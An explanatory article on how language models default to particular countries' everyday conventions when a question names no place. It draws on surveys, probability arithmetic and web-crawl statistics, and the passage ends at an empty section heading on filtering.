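# Cultural defaults in language model answers: whose everyday conventions a model assumes

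## Everyday conventions and questions that name no place

Many everyday questions have different right answers in different places. For example, the emergency phone number is 911 in the United States and Mexico, and 112 in Spain. People who ask a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for the number may well not mention where they live, but the model still answers. When a question names no place or group, the one whose answer the model gives is its *default*.

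The answers to these questions depend on everyday *conventions*, which vary from place to place. A convention is a common practice that serves some social purpose and is arbitrary, meaning that another practice would have served as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives the example of the sari, which women conventionally wear in India but not in Mongolia. Emergency numbers are also conventions, since almost any short number would do, and so is the hour at which people switch from "good morning" to "good afternoon".

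A question is *underspecified* when its right answer depends on a place or group it does not name. *MAPLE* (2026), a paper on training models to take account of place, gives the examples "Which grades are primary school?" and "Which football league is the top flight?" The answer to each depends on the country. "What is the capital of Peru?" is fully specified because it names the country.

A model can do four things with such a question:

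- Commit to one place. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, put 44 underspecified questions to 32 models in up to 12 languages. One reply to the Spanish version of the emergency-number question was simply "911", which is right in Mexico and wrong in Spain.
- List several. When the same researchers asked in Korean for "my international phone code", one model replied that it depends on location, then gave the codes for Korea, for the US and Canada, and for Japan.
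- Speak in generalities. "Call your local emergency services" is true everywhere and leaves the user with nothing to dial.
- Ask. "Which country are you in?" gets the missing fact, at the price of a delay.

Real replies often mix these, for instance by giving 911 and adding that other countries have other numbers.

### How far people in one place agree

"The right answer in France" can mean what everyone in France does, or what slightly more than half of people there do. For measurement units, it is close to what everyone does. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) used units in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* to test whether models adapt to a user's culture, because each country standardises them. For example, a French user expects an oven temperature in Celsius and an American user expects it in Fahrenheit. The researchers still had to leave the United Kingdom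 out of the questions on distance and room size, because people there mix metric and imperial units.

Cheek-kissing conventions are much less uniform. Between 2016 and 2019, the linguist Mathieu Avanzi ran online surveys asking people who had grown up in Belgium, France or Switzerland how many kisses they give to greet someone close to them. His first map of the results used more than 18,600 answers, according to The Conversation's *Do you greet friends and family with a kiss*. In Belgium, nearly everyone answered one. Two was the usual answer in most of France and in French-speaking Switzerland, but about 70% answered one in the north of Finistère, at the tip of Brittany, and the usual answer also differed from two in Languedoc and the south of the Rhône-Alpes region. A *subgroup* is a region or community, such as northern Finistère, that has its own convention within a larger population.

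On Avanzi's map, four kisses is the most frequent answer in parts of northern France, though two is a close second in the same districts. Four is more common among older people, mainly in eastern Brittany and the Loire, but it is also popular with some under-25s in Champagne. The Connexion's *Which cheek?* describes a similar spread on a French website that collects reports from the public, with a sizeable minority giving four kisses across many northern areas and some people in Corsica and Ain favouring five. Respondents chose to take part in both surveys, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the broad pattern. Avanzi's map also colours each district by its most frequent answer, so a near tie looks the same as unanimity. A model that answers "two" for the whole of France makes the same simplification on a larger scale.

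In 2022, after a Reddit user recalled waiting in a Swedish friend's room while the friend's family ate, an international argument began under the hashtag Swedengate about whether to feed a visitor who is still in the house at dinner time. Håkan Jönsson, an ethnologist at Lund University, sent out a questionnaire about it and received 400 responses in a week, where 70 to 100 would have been normal (Lund University, *Swedengate*). Many respondents had encountered the custom of leaving a guest to wait when they were children. Some found it rude or hostile, while others never thought about it and enjoyed having their friend's toys to themselves. Jönsson (2023), in *Swedengate*, also records relief at not having to eat strange food with other people.

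The custom was also narrower than the online version. It applied to the hot evening meal, and a family would often call the visiting child down for dessert. Part of the reasoning was that feeding someone else's child implied that the child's own parents didn't feed them. The questionnaire was open-ended and people chose whether to answer, so it shows the range of experiences but not how many Swedish families behaved this way.

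YouGov's *Daily Survey* (2022) asked 1,000 adult US citizens what they would generally do with an unexpected guest at mealtime. Of these, 72% would invite the guest to eat, 10% would let the guest stay without offering food, 8% would encourage the guest to leave first, and the rest were not sure. YouGov's *Do Americans feed their guests* (2022) reports that the share willing to offer food ranged from 63% in the Northeast to 79% in the Midwest. The difference by age was about twice as large, with roughly nine in ten people over 65 willing to offer food, compared with 56% of those under 30. Midwesterners were also less likely to want an invitation to eat themselves (52%) than to offer one.

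The poll's margin of error is 3.4 points for the whole sample and larger for any single region, so the two-point gap between the West and South could easily be sampling error, but the gap between the Midwest and Northeast is probably real. The poll also can't be used to rank Americans against Swedes, because its question was about guests in general and Swedengate was about children's playmates.

Words for the parts of the day also vary, though less visibly. Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez (2018), in *Grounding the Semantics of Part-of-Day Nouns Worldwide using Twitter*, gathered about 10.5 million tweets containing greetings and worked out the local time of each. The average "good afternoon" was tweeted at 13:26 in the United States and at 16:44 in Spain. The gap is partly due to vocabulary, since Spanish has one word, *tarde*, for both afternoon and evening, and partly due to habit. In Spain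 the morning greeting is more common until about 14:00, and the afternoon one is clearly more common only by 14:40. Greeting times also differed within the United States, where people tweeted "buenos días" at 08:09 on average, 24 minutes earlier than "good morning".

In *Good Night at 4 pm*, Shwartz (2022) asked 349 online workers in the United States, India, Brazil and Italy when morning, noon, afternoon, evening and night start and end. Answers were fairly consistent across countries for morning and noon but differed more for afternoon and evening. In Brazil the average start of night was 3:16 in the afternoon, largely because Portuguese uses *noite* for both evening and night. Some workers added that their answer would change with the season. The question "when does evening start?" has no exact answer even when the country is named, unlike the question about the emergency number.

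### Why people leave the place out

A person in Lyon who asks a neighbour for the emergency number does not add "in France". The philosopher H. P. Grice explained such brevity with maxims that cooperative speakers follow, including one to give as much information as the conversation needs and no more. Listeners infer the rest, usually automatically. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party and she replies that she has to work. Alan understands that she is not going, partly because he knows that going to the party is not work. Grice's term for this, implicature, covers statements, so a question that leaves out the country is not strictly an example, but the speaker relies on shared background in the same way.

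Leaving a convention unstated saves words, but it fails when the other person doesn't share the convention, and neither side may notice. In UBC Language Sciences' *Good night at 4 pm* (2022), an interview about her study, Shwartz describes arranging to go sightseeing with an American friend, who texted that they could meet in the afternoon. She asked why so late. He meant any time after 12, but she had read "afternoon" like its Hebrew equivalent, which people typically use for later in the day. He had no reason to explain the word, since to him it had only one meaning.

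Advising users to name their country may not solve this, because they first have to know that the answer varies, and people often never think of their most local habits as local. As Jönsson puts it in Lund University's article, "Obvious habits are rarely verbalised".

A language model may share no background with the user. The neighbour in Lyon shares the asker's location, but the model has only the text of the conversation and anything the company running the service adds to it, such as an approximate location. That text may contain *cues*, which are hints about the user's place or group, such as a name, a shop or a spelling. The language of the question is also a cue, but often a weak one. French is an official language in 29 countries, as Mor-Lan and colleagues point out, so a question in French about the end of the tax year still has many right answers. They therefore use the *locale*,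 a country or region together with the language used there, as their unit of analysis.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in a text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers train the model by running it over an enormous collection of writing and repeatedly adjusting its billions of internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. To write an answer, software picks one token using the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many recent models write out reasoning in the same way before the reply.

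As an invented example, suppose a model completes "The emergency number is" with 911 at a probability of 70%, 112 at 20%, and anything else at 10%. Software that always picks the most likely continuation will print 911 every time. Software that picks at random in proportion to the probabilities will print 911 about seven times in ten. Neither method includes a separate step to determine where the user is. When people say that a model "assumes" the United States, they may mean only that its answers fit the United States more often than the question warrants.

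A model that has had only this training is a *base model*. It continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in a quiz. An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model that developers have trained further, on example answers and on ratings from people or automated graders, to behave as an assistant. Chat products use instruction-tuned models.

Instruction tuning changes which of the four responses a user is likely to see. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that base models tend to commit to one answer, while instruction-tuned models tend to list more. In 18.2% of the instruction-tuned models' replies, the study's automated judge found neither a right answer for any relevant country nor a US answer. That group would include generalities, requests for the user's location and plain mistakes, and the figure does not separate them.

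### Defaults, ignorance and stereotypes

A user in Madrid who asks for the emergency number and gets "911" cannot tell whether the model doesn't know the Spanish number or knows it and gave another. Asking again and naming Spain can settle this. If the model then gives 112, the first reply came from a default; otherwise, the model doesn't know the number. "Knowing" a convention here means only giving the right answer when the question explicitly calls for it. Such defaults predate today's chat assistants. *SituatedQA (2021)* found that question-answering systems leaned heavily towards answers for the United States or India when a question named no place.

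Miao and colleagues separated the two problems experimentally. They wrote conversations that hint at a user's country, for example through a purchase at Fnac.com, a French shop, and end with a question about a picture, such as what the temperature is. When asked, the best model in each family named the user's country around 80% of the time after one cue and almost always after two. The models' use of that country's units in their answers improved much more slowly. When the researchers told the models to work out the user's background before answering, the strongest ones chose units at least about as accurately as they identified countries. These models had the relevant facts but had not been combining them. Meta's Llama 3.2 did poorly on units even when the user stated the country, which looks more like ignorance.

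A single correct answer is weak evidence of which country's conventions a model assumes. The legal drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States, so a model that replies "21" to a question in Indonesian may have given the local rule or the American one. Measuring a default therefore requires asking many questions and correcting for the answers that countries share.

A stereotype is a different fault. It is a false or oversimplified claim about a group that the speaker names. For example, "Swedes don't feed their guests" takes a custom that some families followed with children's playmates, at one meal of the day, and turns it into a national trait. The bare reply "911" contains no claim about Spaniards. Correcting the fault in that reply can make stereotyping more likely, because a model that adapts its answers to a user's apparent culture has more occasions to generalise about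 that culture. Miao and colleagues list perpetuating stereotypes among the risks of personalising too much, along with neglecting people who belong to two cultures.

### Conventions, values and opinions

Earlier research on culture in language models focused on values and opinions. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023) compared a model's answers with people's responses to international surveys and found that, by default, the model's answers were closest to those from the United States and some European and South American countries. *Which Humans?* (Atari et al., 2023) found that a model's answers to psychological questionnaires most resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that the resemblance was weaker for countries culturally more distant from the United States.

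Naming the country can settle a question about conventions, but not one about values. The emergency number depends only on the country, whereas people in any one country will disagree about whether divorce is acceptable. A survey can measure how they divide, but it cannot make one side's answer correct. Kisses and mealtimes lie in between, since people in one district may act differently, but a survey can still check what most of them do. The same custom can raise both kinds of question. Whether Swedish families used to feed visiting children is a question about a convention, while whether it was rude not to is a question about values, on which Jönsson's respondents did not agree.

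## How many groups become one answer

A model's training text comes from people with many conventions, but a short reply can follow only one of them. In an invented example, people in countries A, B and C share a language but answer the question "What should I bring to a dinner?" differently. Guests bring wine in A, flowers in B and fruit in C. Country A has 50% of the language's speakers, B has 30% and C has 20%. The training text about dinner guests is more lopsided, with 75% following A's custom, 20% following B's and 5% following C's.

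### A weighted sum over groups

When the question names no country, the probability of any one answer is a sum with one term for each group g:

P(answer | question) = sum over groups g of P(g | question) × P(answer | g, question)

The bar means "given". P(g | question) is the *group weight*, the probability the model in effect gives each group when it answers. In the example it is 75% for A, 20% for B and 5% for C. P(answer | g, question) is the probability of the answer within one group. Suppose for now that everyone in each country follows its custom and that the model has learned this perfectly. "Fruit" then has a probability of 0.75 × 0 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.05 × 1, or 5%.

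Statisticians call a sum of this kind a mixture. Miao and colleagues use the same formula, with the user's cultural background as the group, to describe how an ideal assistant would handle a question about units. It would weight each country's unit by how likely the user is to come from that country.

When groups share an answer, their weights add. If guests in B also brought fruit, "fruit" would rise to 25% even though C's weight had not changed. In practice, the probability within a group is also rarely all on one answer. Two kisses is the usual greeting in France, but some districts favour one or four, so even a perfect model would spread its probability over several numbers.

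### Speakers, text and askers

The number of people who live by a convention, the amount of text about it, and the number of people who ask are three different quantities that are easy to confuse. In the example, C has 20% of the speakers and 5% of the text, and neither figure determines its share of the people who ask.

Someone who asks "What should I bring?" is asking about one particular dinner, so a useful weight for each group would reflect who is asking. Training on text cannot supply such weights, because the weights it produces reflect which customs tend to follow similar questions in documents. The writers of those documents may not live in the country they describe. For example, visitors from A may have written much of the text about dinners in C.

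Suppose a phone company in C gives the assistant to all its customers, so that 60% of questions now come from C, 25% from A and 15% from B. The training text hasn't changed, so the model still answers "wine" 75% of the time, and only about a quarter of users get their own country's custom. The figure would be 44.5% if each country's share of users matched its share of speakers.

Places with more people often produce more text, so the effects of population and text are easy to confuse. Mor-Lan and colleagues call models "demographic probability engines" because answers for more populous places appear more often, but population can affect a model's training only through the documents people produce.

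### From probabilities to a printed answer

Software that samples in proportion to the probabilities answers "fruit" in one reply out of 20. Many services first adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5 the power is 2, so the three probabilities become 0.5625, 0.04 and 0.0025. Dividing each by their total, 0.605, gives about 93% for wine, 6.6% for flowers and 0.4% for fruit, so C's custom appears in about one reply out of 240. At a temperature of 0, which researchers often choose to make results repeatable, the software always chooses the most likely answer, which here is wine.

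Nucleus sampling, another common method, keeps the most likely options until their combined probability reaches a chosen total and discards the rest. If the total is 90%, wine and flowers together reach it, and the software discards fruit. Someone who collected hundreds of replies would see both wine and flowers but no fruit, and might wrongly conclude that the model had never learned C's custom.

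Raising the temperature above 1 has the opposite effect. At 2, the shares are about 56%, 29% and 15%, which happens to be close to the split among speakers. But that setting would also produce more misspellings and more customs that no country has.

Temperature acts on each token, not on whole answers, so this arithmetic is exact only when the first token determines which custom the answer follows. Instruction tuning can also sharpen the probabilities before the software adjusts them.

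The method of picking an answer matters a lot in real models. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll on values and beliefs, to four small instruction-tuned models. He measured how far their answers were from those of people in several countries, on a scale where the United States and the United Kingdom differ by 0.009 and Germany and Iran by 0.069. When a Mistral model explained its reasoning first and the software sampled its answers, it was 0.022 away from American respondents, about as far as one Western country is from another. When the software always took the most likely token, the distance for the same model and questions was 0.188.

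### Why a hint does less for a small group

A cue in the conversation changes the group weights according to Bayes' rule. Each group's new weight is its old weight times the probability of the cue in that group's text, rescaled so that the weights add up to 100%. For example, the user might mention a shop whose name is ten times as likely to appear in C's text as in A's or B's. C's weight then rises from 5 to 50, while A's stays at 75 and B's at 20. Out of the new total of 145, C has about 34%, and A still has the largest share at 52%.

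Software that always picks the most likely answer would therefore still print "wine". It would switch to "fruit" only if a cue were more than 15 times more likely in C's text than in A's, because A starts with 15 times C's weight. A cue 100 times more likely in C's text raises C's weight to 84%, but about one in six sampled replies would still be wrong.

A tenfold cue pointing to A would raise A to 97%, and one pointing to B would raise B to 71%. So people in C have to reveal more about themselves than people in A to get an answer that fits. Two independent tenfold cues would be as strong as one hundredfold cue, but real cues often overlap. For example, a first name and a surname that are both typical of C tend to occur together, so the second adds little information.

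Bayes' rule describes how far a model should shift its probabilities in response to a cue, and real models often shift them less. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested base models with up to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers adjusted in training). In one test, they measured the odds that a speaker's favourite author is William Shakespeare rather than Jane Austen, before and after the speaker mentions a preference for "social observers". They used the probability that the model assigned to that remark after each author's name to calculate how far the odds should move.

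The models tended to move in the right direction but not far enough. On a logarithmic scale where 1 is a full update, the models in the paper's main comparison scored between about 0.3 and 0.48. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 0.46. If the same held for cues about place, a tenfold cue would affect Llama as if it were slightly less than threefold, and C would rise from 5% to 13% instead of 34%. A hundredfold cue would raise C to 30% instead of 84%. The researchers could not fully explain the shortfall, and they did not test instruction-tuned models.

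Reasoning before answering makes a model's probabilities much more accurate, at least when the model has all the numbers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models a set of invented protein classes, a starting probability for each, and the exact chances of every experimental result. Without reasoning, the models were far from the correct probabilities after only a few experiments, but recent models that reasoned first computed them almost exactly. When a user mentions a shop, the model isn't told how often the shop's name occurs in each country's text, so it would have to estimate those frequencies. Exact arithmetic also would not make a weak cue more informative, since 34% is already the exact result.

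### What survey statistics can repair

Pollsters have long worked with samples that do not match the population. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2024) treats a training set as a sample of a population, with many of the same sources of error as a survey.

*Terms used in official statistics*, from Poland's statistics office (GUS), defines coverage error as the error that occurs when the list behind a survey leaves out part of the population or includes outsiders. Nonresponse error occurs when some of the people chosen do not take part and differ from those who do. If a community in C publishes nothing online, its absence from the training text resembles a coverage error. People in C who post every day but never about dinner are closer to nonrespondents. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) uses "coverage bias" to describe how training data under-represents the views of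 rural populations and minority-language communities.

Adding more training text in the same proportions would not solve this, because C would stay at 5%. A larger sample reduces sampling error, the chance variation between samples, but coverage error exists before anyone draws a sample, as *TED-On* (2019) points out in applying survey methods to online data. *balance* (2023), a paper on software for correcting biased samples, gives the example of a magazine that wrongly predicted an election because the people it set out to poll did not match the voters.

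Poststratification is one standard correction. The statistician divides the sample into cells, for instance by region and age, estimates the answer in each cell, and weights each estimate by the cell's share of the census. *Bounding MrP* (2026) gives the formula as a sum over cells of census share times estimate. This is the mixture formula with census shares in place of the group weights. In the example, C has 20% of the speakers and 5% of the text, so each piece of C's text would count four times. B's text would count one and a half times and A's two-thirds.

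The correction requires knowing which country each text belongs to, and it multiplies any errors in C's text along with everything else. It also cannot supply evidence that the text lacks. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026) makes this point about languages, noting that without extra assumptions, reweighting requests in English cannot show how people behave in other languages. If C had no text at all, multiplying its share by four would still give zero, and under Bayes' rule no cue could raise it.

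Even a perfect correction makes the model answer "wine" 50% of the time, "flowers" 30% and "fruit" 20%, so a user in C still gets the wrong custom in 80% of replies. Users as a whole also get the right custom less often than before. The last column below assumes that each group makes up the same share of askers as of speakers.

| How the software picks | Wine (A) | Flowers (B) | Fruit (C) | Users who get their own custom |
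|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to text | 75% | 20% | 5% | 44.5% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 93% | 6.6% | 0.4% | 48.6% |
| Always the likeliest | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| In proportion to speakers | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |

The representative method comes last because it gives each user the custom of a randomly chosen speaker, which is right only when the user and speaker come from the same country. Always answering "wine" is right more often, but it is wrong for everyone in B and C. No method that gives one custom without knowing the user's country can be right more than 50% of the time here.

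Giving a representative answer is therefore a different aim from giving a correct one. A researcher who uses a model to simulate a poll wants its answers to vary in the same proportions as the population's. Someone going to a dinner in C wants the answer that is correct there, which is fruit, regardless of C's share of the population.

### A wrong weight or a wrong custom

So far the model's estimates of every custom have been perfect, and users in C have lost out only because of the group weight. A model can also estimate C's custom poorly. Suppose there is little text about C and visitors wrote some of it, so that even when the question names C, the model answers "fruit" only 60% of the time and "wine" otherwise. With no country named, "fruit" now gets 5% × 60%, or 3%. Naming C raises C's weight to 100%, but 40% of the answers are still wrong. Reducing that error would take better text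 about C, or a reference source that the model can look up, rather than better weights.

Pollsters also struggle to estimate small groups. *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data* (2023) explains that estimates for groups with few respondents are unstable, and that statisticians steady them by borrowing information from other groups. One poll on the 2020 presidential election in Belarus had 700 cells, each a combination of sex, age, education, region and type of area. According to *Multilevel regression with poststratification for the national level Viber/Street poll* (2020), the poll's statistical model used overall or nearby averages to smooth the estimates for cells with too little data.

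Using neighbours' data to help estimate a small group's answer works well when the groups are similar, as they often are in voting. It is riskier for conventions, which can change completely at a border. If guests bring fruit in C and wine in A, data from A does not improve the estimate for C.

Training a neural network includes no deliberate step that combines many groups' conventions into one answer, but it may have a similar effect. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' descriptions of different countries with survey results on six cultural dimensions. The descriptions were very close to one another, near the middle of nearly every scale, and clearly different from the survey results. The study measured values, so it is only indirect evidence about conventions such as dinner gifts.

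### How well the formula fits real models

The formula is an idealised description of a model's answers. It does not describe the calculation inside the neural network, which contains no list of countries with a weight beside each.

An experiment in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) shows how a network can behave like a mixture without such a list. Andreas generated 10,000 short documents for an imaginary encyclopedia with three kinds of author in equal numbers. The first kind believed one set of statements, the second believed a different set, and the third believed both sets, contradictions included. No document named its author. Andreas then trained a small network on these documents and had it write new ones. Of the new documents, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. A simple statistical test could identify the kind of author with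 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of a document.

The experiment also suggests that a model's own words act as cues. In the dinner example, once a reply recommends wine, the conversation looks like text from A, so a follow-up question about when to arrive is likely to get A's answer too. Andreas cautions that real language models do not infer their authors so cleanly.

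Researchers disagree about how closely models follow Bayes' rule in general. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposed that a model trained on a mixture infers a hidden concept from its prompt, much as the formula is used to infer a group. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested several models, including GPT-4, on a condition that such inference must meet. If a model fills in missing data with its own predictions, its later predictions should stay the same on average, but in longer runs they drifted. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) still models persona adoption by combining prior odds with evidence from the context. Bayes' rule seems to predict the direction of a change reasonably well but its exact size poorly.

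Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that a model learns to simulate many characters in its initial training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, the model does not imitate a different writer from its training data for each answer, and the Assistant's habits may not match those of any one country.

With a single set of weights, the formula can produce the mix of American and non-American defaults that Miao and colleagues found. When a conversation contained no cues and a model named a country, it most often named the United States. The models mostly answered in metric units, which Americans do not generally use, but gave prices in dollars. Suppose the United States has 40% of the weight and many other countries share the remaining 60%. The United States is then the most likely country. Metric units are still the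 most likely units because the other countries' weights add together, while the dollar is the most likely currency because those weights are split among many currencies.

Word frequency is a rival explanation, but it fits only some of the results. In a large collection of web text, "USD" appeared about twice as often as all the other currencies in the study combined, which fits the models' use of dollar prices. But imperial units made up about 70% of the mentions of speed, and the models leaned towards metric units overall.

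The same study found a gap between naming a user's country and using that country's units. This gap is harder to reconcile with the formula, which applies the same weights to both answers.

A model can also match a population's average answers without resembling a mixture of its members. If the model took on one kind of person in each conversation and kept to it, its answers to different questions would correlate as they do among real people, whose views on religion help predict their views on family. Libovický compared these correlation patterns and found that any two of the countries he checked differed by between 0.64 and 0.95. The Mistral setup that came so close to the average American answers differed from the American pattern by 1.62, and its answers were more strongly correlated than people's are.

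### The objection from instability

A more basic objection is that there may be no stable group weight to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 opinion questions to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They changed details that should not matter, such as whether the options started with "very important" or "not at all important", and whether the model replied with a number or the full text of an option. The answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in 15 countries on the same scale.

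Less direct tests also gave unstable results. Khan and colleagues asked models to choose between cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. When the models had to give reasons before rating the letters, their preferences changed significantly on three of the six dimensions. The researchers also reexamined an earlier finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The model ranked countries when a four-point scale forced a choice, but it chose neutral in every comparison when they added a neutral option.

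They also warn against generalising from a few topics. When countries were grouped by only one or two cultural dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six little better than chance, both for human data and for models. So a model that follows one country's custom on dinner gifts may follow another's on greetings.

A model can also give inconsistent answers in separate chats. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film's score passing a lower or a higher threshold. Answers from separate chats broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule. Within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in only 10%. The weights a model gives different groups are probably not much more consistent from one chat to the next.

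*Measuring and Reporting Sources of Error in Surveys* (Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, 2001) treats the effects of a questionnaire as measurement error, separate from errors in who the sample covers. Similarly, the wording of a prompt can change a model's answer even if the balance of its training text is fixed.

The objection is strong against precise claims but weaker against broad ones. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) gave twelve models ten survey questions to place them on a map of national values. In 49 of 117 cases, the noise in a model's answers from repeated runs and rewordings was larger than the differences between models. Changing the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries. Even so, every model that could be placed, including four from China, fell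 in the half of the map for societies that emphasise self-expression, and the study again found a general lean towards Western, English-speaking countries.

Khan and colleagues likewise say that their results do not make such evaluations fundamentally invalid. They tested models on values, where a model can choose a midpoint or claim to have no preference. A question about an emergency number is harder to answer in those ways, so answers about conventions may be more consistent, but these studies did not test that.

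A group weight is best understood as an average over many wordings and questions. If "fruit" appears in 5% of replies to one phrasing and 12% of replies to another, neither figure alone is C's weight. The difference between the two doesn't measure C's share of the training text, but a large gap between A and C that persists across phrasings is much less likely to be noise.

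## Whose writing describes everyday customs

In the dinner example, country C had 20% of the speakers but only 5% of the text. Real gaps of this kind build up in stages. Before a custom can affect a model, someone must write about it on a public web page, a crawler must find the page, filters must keep it, and the developers must include enough text in the page's language in the final training mix.

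### Who writes on the open web

People without internet access write no web pages. Many people with access write mainly in private chats and on social media, which crawlers often can't read. *Global Syntactic Variation in Seven Languages* (2021) compared web pages collected between 2014 and 2017 with posts on Twitter. Together the two sources covered 199 countries, but 33 appeared only on Twitter and 30 only on the web.

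A country can be missing from such data even if its people publish a lot, because researchers often identify a website's country by its address ending, such as .nz for New Zealand. *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* (2020) points out that some countries' sites rarely use their national ending, and that some national endings serve other purposes.

People also don't always write in the language they speak at home. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers but accounts for only 0.01% of the pages in a 2026 web crawl, as Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený report in *M-GATE* (2026), a test of models' language skills. They note that English dominates the Philippine internet. A Filipino who writes about what guests bring to dinner may well do so in English, so a model answering a question about that custom in Tagalog has little Tagalog text to draw on.

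### What a crawler collects

Many open training sets start from the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit whose crawler begins with a list of addresses, follows the links it finds and saves copies of the pages. The table shows some languages' shares of its March 2026 crawl and their numbers of speakers, including second-language speakers. Both sets of figures come from Burkert and colleagues, and the last column divides one by the other.

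| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages | Share per 10 million speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.1% | under 0.28% |
| German | 135 | 6.0% | 0.44% |
| Japanese | 125 | 5.7% | 0.46% |
| Chinese | 1,100 | 5.0% | 0.05% |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.7% | 0.08% |
| French | 310 | 4.6% | 0.15% |
| Czech | 10 | 1.2% | 1.15% |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.1% | 0.06% |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | 0.02% |
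| Tagalog | 80 | 0.01% | 0.001% |

English has by far the most web pages, but Czech, German and Japanese have more per speaker. German has about 25 times as many pages per speaker as Arabic. These figures depend on software that recognises only 160 languages and probably misses some pages in scripts such as Khmer and Ethiopic. W3Techs (2026) counts websites instead of pages and puts English's share higher, at 49.7%.

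Models tend to handle a language better the larger its share of the crawl. Burkert and colleagues had models translate English texts into 29 other languages and back. The quality of the final English text correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of the language's share.

The crawler can also change a country's share. Pages under .uk fell from 1.75% of the archive in 2022 to 0.77% in 2023, then rose to 2.09% in 2024. The shares of .br (Brazil) and .au (Australia) also roughly halved and recovered. People in all three countries are unlikely to have published much less in the same year, so the crawling was probably the cause.

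Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English. In October 2024 it began asking volunteers for the addresses of web pages in other languages. A year later, 67 people had contributed more than 4,700 addresses to the crawler's starting list, according to Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025). Each address can lead the crawler to many more pages, but the effort is small compared with an archive of billions of pages.

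### Which countries the pages come from

The language of a page often doesn't show which country it comes from. The simplest clue is the ending of its address. By this measure, 29.7% of the pages Common Crawl has collected in 2026 are European, 8.9% Asian, 3% South American and 0.6% African. Another 45% have addresses ending in .com or .net, which belong to no country. Only 1.6% count as North American, mainly because few American sites use .us.

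The measure is more informative for countries whose sites use the national ending. Spain's .es has 0.93% of pages. South America's endings have 2.97%, but 1.72 points of that are Brazil's, leaving 1.25% for the rest of the continent, which has several times Spain's population. Some of the gap may come from Latin American sites that use .com. Brazil is ahead of Portugal, its former colonizer, since .br is one of the 16 most common endings and .pt is not. France's .fr has 1.88% of pages, about three times the share of all African endings combined, although a large part of the world's French speakers live in Africa.

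*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages in C4, a widely used collection of English web text. Servers in India hosted 3.4% as many pages as those in the United States, and servers in Nigeria 0.03% as many, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. But server location is weak evidence of who wrote a page, since a newspaper in Lagos may rent space on a server in Virginia. *AboutMe* (2024) instead used websites' descriptions of themselves and linked 63% of sites to at least one country. Most of those sites were American or British.

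Spelling can hint at where a writer is from, even on .com pages. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British variants and counted them in six training collections. American spellings had average shares of 73% to 87%, depending on the collection, and American vocabulary had 61% to 75%. Wikipedia was the most balanced on both. These counts don't establish writers' nationalities, because many people outside the United States use American spelling, and an Indian writer who uses British spelling adds to the British count.

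Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026), in *FineWeb-CLaR*, tried to assign a region to each of 30.9 billion documents from their web addresses. The documents came from FineWeb, an open collection of English web text, and FineWeb-2, its counterpart for other languages. They could place only 26% of the documents, and only 8% with high confidence. In the high-confidence group, the assigned region matched the one the page declared in only 41% of the cases they could check. The largest locale was British English, with 1.33 billion documents, probably because British sites often use .uk while American sites use .com.

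Each of 19 world regions had at least 50 documents on each of 14 cultural topics, but the amounts differed by a factor of more than 100. Some individual locales had very little text. For example, the researchers found only 546 documents in Chichewa that they could place in Malawi. In about a third of the locales with enough text to analyse, one website supplied more than half of the documents. In 83 locales, all of the documents came from a single website, typically a multilingual portal or a site filled with machine translations. Text labelled as coming from a small locale may therefore contain little by anyone who lives there.

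Regions that share a language also write about different things. Al Ghussin and colleagues compared the mix of topics between pairs of regions, using a distance that is 0 for identical mixes. It was 0.079 between Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and 0.071 between Indian and American English. The Spanish and Portuguese pairs they highlight were closer, at 0.035 and 0.028. When they split one locale's documents into random halves, the distance was below 0.002 in 95% of cases, so chance cannot explain the regional differences. It is less certain which topics differ, because the automatic topic labels matched human labels in only 22% of a checked sample.

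### What filters remove

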